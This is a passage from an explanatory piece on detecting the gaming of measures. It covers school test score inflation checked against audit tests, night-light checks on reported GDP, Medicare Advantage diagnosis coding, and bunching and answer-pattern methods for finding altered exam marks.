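The subtraction makes sense only if a standard deviation means much the same on both tests. Random error in pupils' scores makes the standard deviation too large, so the gain measured in standard deviations is too small. With a reliability of 0.9, for example, the gain would look about 5% smaller than it was. The gain in the percentage of pupils who pass is a worse measure, because it depends on how many pupils were near the pass mark. If scores follow a bell curve of constant width, a rise from 90% to 95% reflects a larger gain in scores (0.36 standard deviations) than a rise from 50% to 60% (0.25).

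### How teaching inflates a score

Scores can rise faster than learning without any cheating. Koretz and Béguin's two routes, reallocation of teaching time and coaching, affect the comparison between tests differently. Suppose a state's mathematics test covers only algebra, while the audit test gives algebra and geometry equal weight. Teachers move lessons from geometry to algebra. Algebra improves by 0.4 standard deviations and geometry gets worse by 0.2, so the state test shows a gain of 0.4 and the audit test a gain of about 0.1. Coaching can create a gap even within algebra, because a pupil who has learned to eliminate wrong options on multiple-choice questions cannot use that skill when the audit test requires a written answer. Results for separate topics can therefore give an investigator some idea of the cause. If the audit test shows the same gain in algebra but not in mathematics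 as a whole, the likely cause is reallocation.

Coaching can also teach real mathematics. The Massachusetts preparation book that Koretz and Béguin cite taught pupils that any two sides of a triangle add up to more than the third, because the test often included a question on it. This rule is too small a part of geometry to show that a pupil knows the subject. Teachers can also coach to the marking guides. One teacher said of them, "What's in the rubrics gets done, and what isn't doesn't."

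Both routes depend on knowing the test, so much of the benefit should disappear when a district replaces it. The result is what researchers call the sawtooth pattern, in which scores climb for several years under one test, drop sharply when a new one arrives, and climb again as teachers become familiar with it.

A drop in scores on a new test does not by itself prove that the earlier gains were inflated, since the new test may fit the curriculum less well. A better check is to give the old test, without warning, to a sample of pupils some years after its replacement. If scores on the new test have recovered but these pupils do much worse on the old one than earlier pupils did, the recovery probably reflects familiarity with the new test, since improvement in the subject as a whole should have shown up on both.

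### Kentucky, Texas and New York

Kentucky's state test, KIRIS, showed large gains in the 1990s. RAND's *The Validity of Gains in Scores* examined how much of the gains reflected real learning. In mathematics, the gains on KIRIS were about four times those on NAEP, so by the formula above, about three quarters of the KIRIS gains were unconfirmed.

RAND researchers studying teaching practices in a small group of Texas schools noticed by chance an odd relationship between scores on the state test and scores on their own tests. The schools did not represent the state, so RAND's *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* compared statewide results on the Texas test with those on NAEP. It found that state test scores had risen sharply, while NAEP gains were small and similar to the nation's.

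The paper appeared two weeks before the 2000 presidential election, in which the governor of Texas was a candidate. As Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* pointed out, it also seemed to contradict another RAND team, which had praised the state's progress on NAEP. The two conclusions could both be right, because Texas could have made respectable progress on NAEP while its own test exaggerated that progress several times over.

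*Auditing for Score Inflation Using Self-Monitoring Assessments* (Koretz, Jennings and colleagues, 2016) summarises several studies, including the Kentucky and Texas studies. Gains on state tests were two to six times as large as gains on NAEP, so between half and five sixths of the state gains were not confirmed by NAEP. In an extreme case, scores on one state's fourth-grade reading test rose by about three quarters of a standard deviation while NAEP scores did not rise. A real gain of that size would move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 77th.

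Scores on New York's eighth-grade state mathematics test rose nearly seven times as much in three years as the state's NAEP scores did over a four-year period that included those years. The state's education commissioner and the head of its governing board said publicly that the state test results were misleading and promised less predictable tests.

Inflation can also distort comparisons between groups of pupils. Several of the studies that Koretz and colleagues cite found that poor, Black and Hispanic pupils caught up with white pupils more on state tests than on audit tests. A state that relied on its own figures would overestimate how much it had narrowed the gap.

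These cases are weak evidence of how common severe inflation is, because researchers studied at least some of them after seeing suspicious results. Ratios are also unstable when the audit gain is small. If state scores rise by 0.10, the ratio is 5 when NAEP scores rise by 0.02 and 10 when they rise by 0.01, although the distortion has hardly changed. If NAEP scores fall, the ratio is meaningless.

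People also disagree about how large a gain on the second test should be required to confirm a state's gain. After the No Child Left Behind Act of 2001 tied federal policy to state tests, a panel for NAEP's governing board concluded that any growth on NAEP was enough to confirm growth on a state test, because the tests differed in format and difficulty. Under that rule, a NAEP gain of 0.01 would confirm a state gain of 0.75. Koretz and Béguin object that the panel confused the test with what it is meant to measure. If pupils have improved only on questions in the state's format, that is part of the problem the second test is supposed to detect.

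The audit sample can also change. Wise examined Kentucky's fourth-grade reading results on NAEP, which rose by a statistically significant 5.9 points between 1994 and 1998. Over the same period, the share of pupils excluded from NAEP because of disabilities or limited English rose from 3.9% to 8.9%. If the additional excluded pupils would have scored 40 points below the rest, including them would have lowered the 1998 average by about 2 points and reduced the gain to 3.8, which would no longer be significant. This kind of error makes the audit understate inflation, because it raises the scores used to check for it.

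### Fifteen years of state trends

Earlier attempts to pool many states' results put the average gap at 0.08 standard deviations over two years, but did not allow for random error in the trends. In *Two Watches*, Reardon, Ho and Min (2026) use an error model to estimate the gap from grade 4 and 8 mathematics and reading results from 2009 to 2024.

States publish counts of pupils in bands such as "basic" and "proficient". Reardon and colleagues estimated the averages and spreads that would produce those counts, then corrected the results for random error in pupils' scores. They left out any trend that spanned a change in the state's test or the boundaries between bands, and such changes were common. Between 2013 and 2015, when many states were adopting new tests, only 17% of the possible trends were comparable.

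To avoid searching hardest for test changes where the results looked strange, Reardon and colleagues mixed trends that had large gaps with others that had small ones, and reviewed the states' documents without knowing which were which. They found a few unrecorded test changes, all among the trends with large gaps.

The model treats each observed two-year change as a true change plus an error:

$$\hat\delta_N = \delta_N + e_N, \qquad \hat\delta_T = \delta_T + e_T,$$

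where $N$ stands for NAEP and $T$ for the state test. "True" here means free of random error, not free of inflation. True changes differ from state to state around averages $\gamma_N$ and $\gamma_T$, with variances $\tau_0$ and $\tau_1$ and covariance $\tau_{01}$. The model gives the average gap and the correlation between the two true changes:

$$b = \gamma_T - \gamma_N, \qquad r = \frac{\tau_{01}}{\sqrt{\tau_0\tau_1}}.$$

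Over the whole period, excluding the pandemic, state trends exceeded NAEP trends by 0.051 standard deviations every two years. The table gives the average changes in standard deviations, and small differences are due to rounding.

| Period | State tests | NAEP | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009–11 | 0.094 | 0.026 | 0.068 |
| 2011–13 | 0.043 | 0.033 | 0.009 |
| 2013–15 | 0.053 | −0.033 | 0.086 |
| 2015–17 | 0.023 | −0.013 | 0.036 |
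| 2017–19 | 0.019 | −0.035 | 0.055 |
| 2022–24 | 0.044 | −0.006 | 0.049 |

Since 2013, state scores have risen in each of these periods while NAEP scores have fallen. A gap of 0.05 standard deviations is small compared with the older Kentucky and Texas results, but it would add up to 0.25 over ten years if a state kept the same test and the gap didn't change.

The correlation was harder to estimate because it depends on an error that states do not report. Each year's test contains new questions, and a set of repeated questions ties its scale to the previous year's. A different set of repeated questions would have given a somewhat different trend. Reardon and colleagues estimated the size of this linking error from how much a state's trends varied between grades, a variance of about 0.0042. Judging from NAEP results, real differences between grades accounted for between 0.0004 and 0.0011 of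 this, which leaves roughly 0.003 to 0.004 for linking error.

For the years since 2015, the correlation is 0.58 without accounting for linking error and between 0.74 and 0.83 after accounting for it. An error variance of 0.005 would have raised it to 0.96. The average gap is the same in every case because the model assumes that linking errors push trends up as often as down.

If every state's scores were inflated by the same amount, the gap could be large and the correlation still perfect. A correlation below 1 means that some states' own scores have risen more, relative to NAEP, than others', even after allowing for chance, but it doesn't show which states these are. For one state, subject and grade, the combined error in a two-year comparison is about 0.07 or 0.08 standard deviations, which is more than the average gap. A state's gap would have to be around 0.15 standard deviations for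 chance to be an unlikely explanation.

Reardon and colleagues call the 0.05 a descriptive figure, consistent with inflation but also with pupils making real progress on material that their state teaches and NAEP covers less fully. The correlations were generally lower for reading than for mathematics, perhaps because state English language arts tests include skills that NAEP's reading test does not.

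The timing is also inconclusive. Theories of inflation predict the largest gaps in a test's early years, but the gap was smaller in 2015–17, when many tests were new, than in 2017–19. The gap briefly reversed during the pandemic, when much of school accountability paused. Between 2019 and 2022, state scores fell by 0.162 and NAEP scores by 0.143. The reversal would fit an explanation based on incentives, but it is weak evidence because so much else changed in those years.

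An inflated test can still be informative. To predict the NAEP change from state results alone, Reardon and colleagues use

$$\delta_N^* = \gamma_N + \frac{\tau_{01}}{\tau_1 + \sigma_T}(\hat\delta_T - \gamma_T),$$

where $\sigma_T$ is the variance of the error in the state trend. With the figures since 2015, the fraction is about 0.26. If a state's own scores rise by 0.13, which is 0.10 more than average, the predicted NAEP change is $-0.018 + 0.026$, or a rise of just under 0.01. The typical error of such a prediction is 0.033, compared with 0.047 for NAEP's own estimate, which suffers from small samples. The prediction works only while the relationship between the tests holds. When Reardon and colleagues predicted periods that they had left out of the calculation, the typical errors ranged from 0.030 to 0.057.

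### Phelps's objections

Richard Phelps, a long-standing critic of this research, disputes both the comparison and the explanation. He argues that pupils have little reason to try hard on a test that does not count, so a low score may reflect boredom rather than ignorance.

This would be a serious problem if researchers compared the two tests in a single year. But suppose that low effort costs pupils $u$ standard deviations on the audit test. The audit gain is then

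$$g_{\text{audit}} = \Delta T - \Delta u,$$

where $\Delta T$ is the real improvement and $\Delta u$ is the change in the cost of low effort. If pupils are equally bored in both years, $\Delta u$ is zero and their boredom drops out. Koretz and Béguin make the same point in words, though they accept that effort can change over time and bias a trend too. To explain the whole of the recent gap, the cost of low effort on NAEP would have to grow by about 0.05 standard deviations every two years. Nobody can rule out some growth of this kind from the scores alone.

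Phelps also disputes the cause of score inflation. In *Source of Lake Wobegon* he argues that the case against high-stakes testing relies on an "antiquated definition" of high stakes and on studies that left out important variables. Early researchers sometimes called a test high-stakes when a bad result brought only unwelcome publicity. Phelps attributes the inflation to lax security, whatever the stakes.

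In the 1980s, John Cannell, a physician, reported that every state claimed to have test scores above the national average. The pattern was named after Lake Wobegon, a fictional town where all the children are above average. Nonpartisan Education Review's *Dismissive Reviews in Education Policy Research* complains that Koretz and his colleagues have misrepresented Cannell, who mainly blamed the scores on cheating, corruption and lax security.

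Phelps is right that a gap between two tests cannot show that formal rewards and penalties caused it. Security matters too, since teachers who have seen this year's questions can coach much more precisely than those who have seen only last year's. But tight security would not stop teachers from dropping topics that never appear on the test, or from noticing patterns in questions that the state has released. Publicity is also a form of pressure, even if nobody loses a job over it. The part of the gain that the second test does not confirm is the same size whatever caused it, so Phelps's objection affects the choice of remedy more than the measurement.

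### Audit questions inside the live test

Koretz and Béguin proposed self-monitoring assessments, which put audit questions inside the high-stakes test. This addresses the problem of effort, because pupils do not know which questions are for audit and so take them as seriously as the rest. The design was also meant to fill the gaps in NAEP, which tests only three grades and not every year.

An audit question covers important material but avoids the test's predictable patterns. For example, a question on Pythagoras' theorem might allow a calculator and have an answer that is not a whole number, so that memorising the 3:4:5 triangle would not help. Other audit questions cover topics that the test has always left out.

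Designers face a difficult choice about when to add audit questions. If they include them from the first year, the audit questions share a scale with the ordinary ones before anyone has had a chance to coach, so a later divergence is easy to interpret. But the designers must then guess which recurring features of the test teachers will exploit. If they wait a few years, they can find out from the preparation books, but by then coaching may have made the repeated questions easier. The usual calculation counts this as learning, which moves the whole scale upwards by an unknown amount and makes the new audit questions look harder than they are.

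One solution is to give both kinds of question to pupils in another state, who have not prepared for this test. But their schools would have to spend time on an exam from which they gain nothing, and the pupils may not try. Another solution is to compare groups of pupils instead of measuring total inflation.

Koretz and colleagues used audit questions in three trials with New York's mathematics tests. Audit questions may simply be harder than ordinary ones, so a lower score on them doesn't by itself show inflation. But suppose that pupils under heavy test preparation get 70% of ordinary questions and 50% of audit questions right, while other pupils get 74% and 58%. The gap is 20 points for the first group and 16 for the second. The extra 4 points suggest that the first group's scores are inflated, provided that the audit questions are not harder for that group for some other reason.

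Koretz and colleagues chose the groups using earlier findings about where test preparation is heaviest. Teachers often concentrate on pupils who scored just below the pass mark the year before, because a small improvement by these pupils raises the school's pass rate. Other research had found that such pupils made extra progress on high-stakes tests but not on low-stakes ones. Schools with many pupils from poor families also tend to drill more.

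In one trial, the state let the researchers put six audit questions into a separate pilot of new questions, but the samples were small and pupils may not have tried hard. In another, they placed up to four audit questions in each version of the live test, which solved both problems but left very few audit questions per pupil. The remaining trial was unplanned. New York had lengthened its tests and added questions on parts of the curriculum it had never tested, and the researchers treated these as audit questions. This gave them many pupils and more questions, though they had no say in what the questions were.

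In many comparisons, the difference in performance between ordinary and audit questions was related to the previous year's near-misses and to school poverty, as expected. A number of others showed no such relationship. New York's scores were already known to be inflated, so these null results are more likely to mean that the method missed inflation than that there was none. Koretz and colleagues attribute them to weak statistical power and designs biased against finding an effect, and call for more research on what makes a good audit question. The trials support audit questions as a possible way to detect inflation, but the researchers did not try to estimate its size. States have shown little interest in developing the method further, and Koretz wrote in 2020 that such redesigns had not affected practice.

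### Reported growth and night lights

Economists have used the same idea to check governments' growth figures. A ruler may gain from announcing strong growth in gross domestic product (GDP), and in many countries the ruler's own officials produce the figure. Satellite measurements of light at night provide a second measure, because growing economies generally give off more light and few governments would think to add lights to support their statistics.

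The economist Luis Martínez compared the two in a 2022 article in the Journal of Political Economy, using figures from 1992 to 2013. Light and GDP have no common unit, so he could not subtract one gain from the other as researchers do with test scores. He compared slopes instead. In simplified form,

$$\text{reported growth} = \beta(1 + \sigma A) \times \text{growth in light},$$

where $A$ is 0 for a democracy and 1 for an autocracy, $\beta$ is the growth that normally goes with an increase in light, and $\sigma$ is the exaggeration. Martínez estimated that autocracies overstate yearly growth by about 35%. If a given increase in light goes with reported growth of 3% in democracies, it goes with about 4% in autocracies.

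Different kinds of growth produce different amounts of light. A new motorway adds light visible from space, but a better harvest or a larger banking sector may not. If autocracies grew in ways that add less light, their growth figures would look exaggerated even if they were accurate. Martínez found that a long list of differences between countries did not explain the result, and that the exaggeration was larger where governments had more reason to exaggerate. This makes an innocent explanation less likely, but does not rule out a difference he did not measure.

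The older satellite sensors blurred light across neighbouring areas and could not register further increases in the brightest city centres. Random error in measured light also flattens the estimated slope, and if it flattened the slope more in democracies, part of the 35% would come from that error. The 35% is also an average over many regimes, so nobody can use it to correct one country's growth figure for a particular year.

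## Estimating what the score would have been without the incentive

Martínez compared autocracies' growth figures with those of democracies, whose governments have less reason to exaggerate. Medicare, the US federal health insurance programme for people over 65 and some younger disabled people, allows a closer comparison. Two of its parts keep similar records about similar patients, but extra diagnoses bring in far more money in one than in the other.

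Traditional Medicare pays doctors and hospitals for each service. Medicare Advantage pays a private insurer a fixed yearly amount for each member, and the insurer pays for the care. A flat payment would reward insurers for avoiding sick people, so officials multiply it by a risk score, which rises with a member's expected cost. The score combines personal details such as age and sex with a weight for each serious condition on record. Officials calculate the weights from spending in traditional Medicare, so the score is a proxy for what a member would cost there. As with the hospital software, cost is an imperfect stand-in for health need.

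Doctors in traditional Medicare mostly bill by procedure and gain little by listing every condition a patient has, but a private insurer gains from almost every condition it can add. *The Medicare Advantage program* (2026), from the Medicare Payment Advisory Commission (MedPAC), which advises Congress on these payments, gives the example of an 80-year-old man with uncomplicated diabetes. In 2022 his insurer would have received $8,010 for him, $6,726 for his age and sex plus $1,284 for the diabetes. If the insurer had also reported vascular disease, worth $3,620, the payment would have risen by 45% to $11,630.

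Whether that rise is distortion depends on what would have happened to the same man in traditional Medicare. If his doctor there would have recorded the vascular disease too, there is none. For any patient,

$$\text{distortion} = S_{\text{private}} - S_{\text{traditional}},$$

where both scores belong to the same person in the same year. Nobody can observe both, so MedPAC estimates the average difference by using people in traditional Medicare as a comparison group.

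### MedPAC's ratio of ratios

MedPAC's term for the tendency to record more diagnoses in private plans is coding intensity. Its method, which Kronick and Chua developed in 2021, needs a second score that insurers cannot raise by adding diagnoses. Analysts predict each person's cost from age, sex, residence in a long-term institution and eligibility for Medicaid, the programme for people on low incomes. If $H$ is the average risk score and $D$ the average of this demographic score, then

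$$\text{coding ratio} = \frac{H_{\text{private}} / H_{\text{traditional}}}{D_{\text{private}} / D_{\text{traditional}}}.$$

In 2024 the average risk score was 1.186 in private plans and 1.028 in traditional Medicare, a ratio of 1.153. The average demographic scores were 1.004 and 1.005, a ratio of 0.999, so based on age, sex and circumstances the two groups should have cost almost the same. Dividing the risk score ratio by the demographic ratio gives 1.154. The averages for both groups use the private plans' mix of Medicaid and institutional patients, so a difference in that mix cannot affect the result.

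People new to Medicare have no diagnoses on file, so their scores depend on demographics alone. They account for 4.4% of the weight in the calculation, and counting their excess as zero lowers the ratio to 1.147. Private plan enrollees' risk scores were therefore 14.7% higher, on average, than those of similar people in traditional Medicare.

The law requires officials to cut private plans' risk scores by at least 5.9% to offset coding, and they have never cut them by more than the minimum. After the cut, the ratio is $1.147 \times 0.941 = 1.079$, which leaves an excess of 7.9%. A cut of 12.8% would have removed this excess. These figures leave out patients with kidney failure, whose payments follow a different formula, but including them changes the total only slightly. KFF's *Decoding Medicare Advantage Coding Intensity* (2026) reports MedPAC's estimates of the uncorrected excess as 2%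 for 2016, 10% for 2023 and a projected 4% for 2026.

The method assumes that people of the same age, sex and circumstances are equally ill in both parts of Medicare. If private plans' members are actually sicker, it counts real illness as coding, and if they are healthier, it misses some of the coding. MedPAC tried adding race and people's original reason for joining Medicare to the demographic score, but no version changed the estimate by as much as one percentage point. This suggests that leaving out those two characteristics does not distort the estimate much, but other differences between the groups still could.

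Better evidence comes from measurements that insurers did not make. Oseran and colleagues (2025), whom MedPAC cites, used laboratory data and found that, after adjusting for age and sex, obesity, high blood pressure, high cholesterol and chronic kidney disease were no more common in private plans than in traditional Medicare, although diabetes was. Yet Kronick and colleagues found that private plans' payment records listed obesity 96% more often, and moderate kidney disease 56% more often, than traditional Medicare's records did. For those two conditions, at least, a difference in illness is unlikely to explain the difference in records.

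### Favourable selection

MedPAC projects that in 2026 the government will pay private plans $76 billion, or 14%, more than it would have spent on the same people in traditional Medicare. Coding accounts for only $22 billion of this. Another $57 billion comes from favourable selection, which means that plans enrol people who cost less than their scores predict. Other differences reduce the total by about $3 billion.

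A man may have three serious conditions, all correctly recorded, and still cost less than most people with those conditions because he dislikes going to the doctor. If people like him tend to choose private plans, the government overpays even though nobody has added anything to the records. The effect resembles the shortfall among top scorers, except that here people select themselves into the private plans.

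MedPAC separates the two effects by measuring selection before insurers can influence a score. It compares what people spent in traditional Medicare, in the year before they switched to a private plan, with what their scores predicted. It then estimates how the gap would have changed over time by following similar people who stayed in traditional Medicare. For 2023, it estimated that members would have cost 91% of the predicted amount, so the overpayment was $1/0.91 - 1$, or about 10%.

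The estimate is weakest for the many members who joined a private plan as soon as they became eligible and so have no record in traditional Medicare. MedPAC assigns them the figures of comparable members who switched from traditional Medicare. The data firm Inovalon studied such people directly, with support from the insurers' trade association, and concluded that private plans attract costlier members. Health Affairs Forefront's *MedPAC Findings Versus the Insurance Industry* (2026), whose co-author Paul Ginsburg was once MedPAC's vice chair, replies that the study covered only 10,287 recent retirees with continuous earlier insurance. Another Inovalon study found more favourable selection among new joiners than MedPAC had.

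### The insurers' reply

Insurers object that a longer list of diagnoses may be a better one. The industry group Better Medicare Alliance's *Coding Practices and Adjustments in Medicare Advantage* (2022) attributes the difference in coding partly to differences in how care is paid for and organised. CRFB's *Reducing Medicare Advantage Overpayments* reports that companies that search records for insurers say their products make the data more accurate. MedPAC accepts part of this argument. It says that doctors in traditional Medicare may leave diagnoses out, and that private plans' extra coding includes fuller documentation as well as fraud, though the available data cannot show how much of each.

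But even honest diagnoses can lead to overpayment, because the weights come from traditional Medicare's incomplete records. Suppose that healthy people cost $5,000 a year and people with a certain disease cost $8,000. Of 100 people in traditional Medicare, 20 have the disease, but doctors record it for only 10. The other 90, including the 10 undiagnosed patients, cost an average of $5,333 each, so officials set the payment at $5,333 without the diagnosis and $8,000 with it. If a private plan enrols an identical group of 100 people and correctly records all 20 cases, it receives about $586,700 for people who would cost $560,000 in traditional Medicare, which is nearly 5% too much.

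The insurers' reply therefore matters more to who is to blame than to the size of the overpayment. The score is supposed to predict cost in traditional Medicare. If it were meant to measure health itself, the reply would matter to the size too, because a plan that finds undiagnosed disease may have better information about its members' health than traditional Medicare does.

There is also reason to doubt that better diagnosis explains most of the gap. Insurers pay staff to search medical charts for conditions that doctors left off their bills, and send people to members' homes for health assessments. In the 2022 records, MedPAC found 9 million conditions that appeared only in a chart review and 5.7 million that appeared only in a health assessment, none of them treated that year. Together, the two practices brought in about $34 billion in 2023 and accounted for about half the coding gap.

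Meyers and colleagues (2025) followed patients whose doctors joined corporate primary care companies. Among those in private plans, risk scores rose by 25% within two years and 35% within five. Neither their use of care nor risk scores based on the drugs they took rose to match. Some newly found conditions need no immediate treatment, but so much extra illness would probably have led to more prescriptions.

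### Redesigning the score

Officials revised the risk model using data on which diagnoses private plans recorded unusually often. The new version, V28, was phased in by thirds from 2024 to 2026. It removed about 2,000 diagnosis codes and limited the weights of some that remained. An earlier MedPAC analysis found that the fifth of private contracts that coded most heavily reported angina, a type of chest pain, 2.5 times as often as traditional Medicare did. Angina no longer raises payments under V28. These contracts also reported diabetes with acute complications twice as often, so V28 gives diabetes the same weight with or without complications, and insurers earn nothing extra by reporting them.

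Johnson (2026), in *Medicare Advantage coding intensity during the first year*, scored the same 2024 members under the old model and V28. Before the 5.9% cut, the gap with traditional Medicare was 18% under the old model and 9% under V28. V28 saved about $10 billion, although it determined only a third of each payment that year.

The revision also dealt with a fault in the flat cut, which takes the same share from every insurer regardless of how heavily it codes. In 2024, organisations covering 16% of members coded so lightly that the cut more than offset their excess, while eight had gaps above 20%. These differences affect competition because plans can spend part of the extra money on benefits such as dental care. In a hypothetical example from MedPAC, raising a plan's average score from 0.97 to 1.03 increases its monthly budget for extra benefits from $15 to $52 a member. An otherwise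 identical plan with an uninflated score and the highest quality rating would get $49.

V28 reduced the gap by an average of 23.3 percentage points for organisations whose gap under the old model was above 25%, and hardly at all for those that coded less than traditional Medicare. But the targeting was imperfect. Three organisations with old gaps between 14.5% and 14.9% had gaps of 8.6%, 0.5% and 11.8% under V28.

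Much of the distortion is also in conditions that a risk model can hardly drop. Among the ten conditions that contributed most to the gap, the deleted codes accounted for 30% of the difference in recording. The remaining 70% was mostly in diabetes, heart failure, chronic lung disease and severe obesity, which are common and expensive. Deleting a code also means that a plan no longer gets extra money for a member who really has the condition and needs treatment for it.

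### The 1.5 to 2% estimate

In 2026 Albanese, Aramanda, Brooks and Klomp, officials at the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, published a much lower figure than MedPAC's. They applied V28 to data from 2022, when the old model was still in use. Adler, Feyman and Ippolito (2026) explain in *Contextualizing new estimates of coding intensity in Medicare advantage* that the officials found V28 would have roughly halved the gap, leaving 1.5 to 2 percentage points after the 5.9% cut.

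The officials used MedPAC's method, and both teams estimated 10% for 2022 under the old model. Buck (2026), in *MedPAC*, a memo for the Better Medicare Alliance, nevertheless took the difference between this range and MedPAC's earlier 10% as a sign of major flaws in that method. The table compares the estimates. The figures marked "about" come from applying or undoing the 5.9% cut.

| Source of estimate | Year | Risk model | Gap before the cut | Gap after the cut |
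|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedPAC | 2022 | Old | 17% | 10% |
| CMS officials | 2022 | V28 | about 8% | 1.5–2% |
| MedPAC | 2024 | V28 alone | 9% | about 2.5% |
| MedPAC | 2026 (projected) | V28 | 10% | 4% |

Most of the disagreement disappears when the two estimates use the same year and risk model. Under V28, the gap before the cut goes from about 8% to 9% to 10% over four years, roughly the growth MedPAC assumes. Health Affairs Forefront and KFF conclude that the two estimates are consistent, as do Chernew, MedPAC's chair, and his colleagues in a separate article. Both teams assumed that members of the two parts of Medicare are equally ill, so their agreement does not support that assumption.

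How fast coding will grow under V28 remains uncertain. The officials' calculation assumes that insurers would have recorded the same diagnoses whichever model set their payments. On the podcast Health Affairs This Week (2026), Ippolito called the study "really static" and said that insurers "reoptimize" whenever the rules change. MedPAC assumes growth of 0.7 percentage points a year, but takes that rate from a single year under the old model. Its previous report used 1.6 points. If coding grew by 1.6 points a year from 2024 onwards, the excess after the cut would be about 5.5% in 2026, and with no growth it would stay at about 2.5%.

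The first results cannot show how insurers will respond, because the 2024 scores depend on diagnoses from 2023, before V28 affected any payment. Earlier corrections did not last. A revision between 2014 and 2016 also removed diagnoses that private plans recorded unusually often, and lowered the gap by about 2.5 points, but MedPAC found that coding grew faster than usual during the change. The flat cut reached 5.9% in 2018, when the uncorrected excess was about 4%, and within five years the excess was 10%. Correa and Patil report in *The Game(ing) isn’t Over* that companies already sell training and AI tools for coding under V28.

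For 2027, CMS has decided to ignore chart-review diagnoses that are not linked to a visit, and expects this to lower payments by 1.5%. Only a third of the diagnoses that chart reviews added in 2022 were unlinked. *Comments on the 2027 Medicare Part C and D Advance Notice* (Fiedler, 2026) warns that insurers may link the records to visits, or get doctors to report the diagnoses themselves. Fiedler suggests a larger flat cut as a possible alternative, which would avoid the cost of the extra paperwork. Insurers could not avoid the cut by relabelling diagnoses, but it would also reduce payments further for plans that code lightly.

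## Finding manipulation in the figures themselves

Some manipulation leaves traces in the figures themselves, so analysts can detect it without a comparison group or a second test. Measuring coding in private Medicare plans, by contrast, required a group of similar patients for whom extra diagnoses brought in little money. The easiest trace to find occurs where a reward depends on reaching a threshold. If the pass mark is 65, a teacher who wants to help pupils has a reason to turn a 63 into a 65, but little reason to change an 80. Too few results then fall just short of the threshold, and too many land on it or just past it. Economists call this pile-up bunching, and they first used it to study taxpayers who report incomes close to the point where a tax rate changes.

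### Counting the missing results

An investigator first decides which scores someone might have altered, and sets them aside. A smooth curve fitted to the counts of all the other scores then gives an expected count for each score in the gap. Let $F_s$ be the actual number of papers with score $s$, $\hat F_s$ the number expected from the curve, and $c$ the pass mark. The estimated number of altered papers is the average of the shortfall below the pass mark and the excess at or above it:

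$$\hat\beta = \frac12\left[\sum_{s<c}(\hat F_s - F_s) + \sum_{s\ge c}(F_s - \hat F_s)\right],$$

where both sums cover only the scores that the investigator set aside. The counts in this table are invented.

| Score | Papers expected | Papers counted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 100 | 70 | −30 |
| 61 | 102 | 66 | −36 |
| 62 | 104 | 62 | −42 |
| 63 | 106 | 58 | −48 |
| 64 | 108 | 54 | −54 |
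| 65 (pass) | 110 | 316 | +206 |

The shortfall is 210 and the excess is 206. Their average gives an estimate of 208 altered papers, or 40% of the 520 that should have narrowly failed. The two figures should roughly agree, because every paper missing from below the pass mark should appear above it. If they differ widely, the investigator has probably chosen the wrong range or the wrong curve.

If 2,000 pupils took this exam, the altered marks raised the pass rate by about ten percentage points but the average score by less than a third of a point. The method cannot identify which papers were altered, because 110 of the 316 pupils with a score of 65 would have scored 65 anyway.

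### The New York Regents examinations

New York's high school pupils must pass Regents examinations in five core subjects to graduate. For many years, teachers marked the papers from their own schools. *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation* (Dee, Dobbie and colleagues, 2019) applied the bunching method to 1.6 million core papers that New York City pupils sat between 2004 and 2010. Teachers had raised the scores on about 44% of the papers that would otherwise have fallen just short of the important pass marks, 55 and 65. These made up nearly 6% of all papers.

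The researchers used the marking rules to work out where manipulation would show up in the scores. Schools had to re-mark maths and science papers that scored from 60 to 64, and teachers could usually find enough partial credit to raise a paper to exactly 65. In English, one more point for an essay typically added four points to the final score, so a 63 became a 67.

Some spikes have causes other than manipulation. On one biology exam, twice as many pupils scored 77 as 76 or 78, only because the conversion table turned two different raw totals into 77. Dee and colleagues corrected for this. They also considered whether teachers were just fixing honest mistakes when they re-marked papers. That would have lowered some marks and pushed others well beyond the threshold, but the extra maths and science papers were almost all exactly at 55 or 65. Tests for younger pupils, which the state marked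 centrally, had no spike at their pass marks.

Rule changes provided a further check. After newspapers reported the odd distribution in February 2011, the state banned re-marking. In June 2010, schools had raised between 62% and 73% of near-misses at the 65 mark, by then the only one that mattered to most pupils. A year later they raised between 13% and 17%. In June 2012, about half the city's high schools sent papers to central marking sites, and manipulation there fell to almost nothing while it stayed at 12% in the others. Manipulation disappeared in 2013, when central marking covered every school.

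The reforms also let the researchers estimate how a raised mark affected a pupil, by comparing pupils who scored near 65 with pupils who scored safely above it, before and after the change. A raised mark increased a pupil's chance of graduating by 16.7 percentage points. It lowered the chance of completing the courses for an advanced diploma by 9.8 points, though the margin of error on that figure just includes zero. Dee and colleagues think that some pupils whose failing marks were not raised went back, learned the basics properly and could then manage harder courses, while others never passed and left without a diploma.

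Teachers' motives are harder to establish. Manipulation was already common in 2001 and 2002, before federal and city officials began judging schools on these exams. When the city ran a randomised trial of staff bonuses, schools that could earn the bonus raised 41% of near-miss scores, while the other schools raised 44%. Teachers most likely wanted to spare their pupils the consequences of failing. Richard Phelps argues that lax security inflates scores whatever the stakes for schools. His argument fits this case well, since manipulation ended when teachers lost the opportunity.

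### Answer patterns in Chicago classrooms

A teacher who fills in the right answers on pupils' answer sheets need not aim at a threshold, but may leave other traces. In *Rotten Apples* (2003), Jacob and Levitt looked for two such traces in Chicago's elementary schools, using every pupil's answer to every question on the city's reading and maths tests from 1993 to 2000.

One trace is a jump in scores that vanishes. Pupils whose teacher altered their answers have learned nothing extra, so they should gain very little on the next year's test. Let $g_t$ be a class's rank for its gain this year, from 0 for the smallest gain to 1 for the largest, and $g_{t+1}$ the rank of the same pupils' gain the year after. The measure is

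$$\text{SCORE} = g_t^2 + (1 - g_{t+1})^2.$$

A class that ranks 0.95 and then 0.10 scores 1.71, while one that ranks 0.95 and then 0.60 scores 1.06. A high score isn't enough to accuse anyone, because a class that was merely lucky will also tend to fall back.

The other trace is in the answers. Jacob and Levitt combined four signs:

- a block of identical answers to consecutive questions that would be very unlikely by chance;
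- unusually similar answers across the whole test;
- answers that are very similar on a few questions but not on the rest;
- pupils who get hard questions right and easy ones wrong, compared with others who have the same total.

In most classes, suspicious answers and vanishing gains are only weakly related. But among the classes with the most suspicious answers, the share with vanishing gains rises steeply. Jacob and Levitt extended the weak relationship in ordinary classes to these suspicious ones and counted the classes above the projection, much as a bunching study counts papers above a curve. They estimated that serious cheating occurred in 4% to 5% of classrooms a year. The estimate ranged from 3.4% to 5.6% depending on the cut-off for what counts as suspicious.

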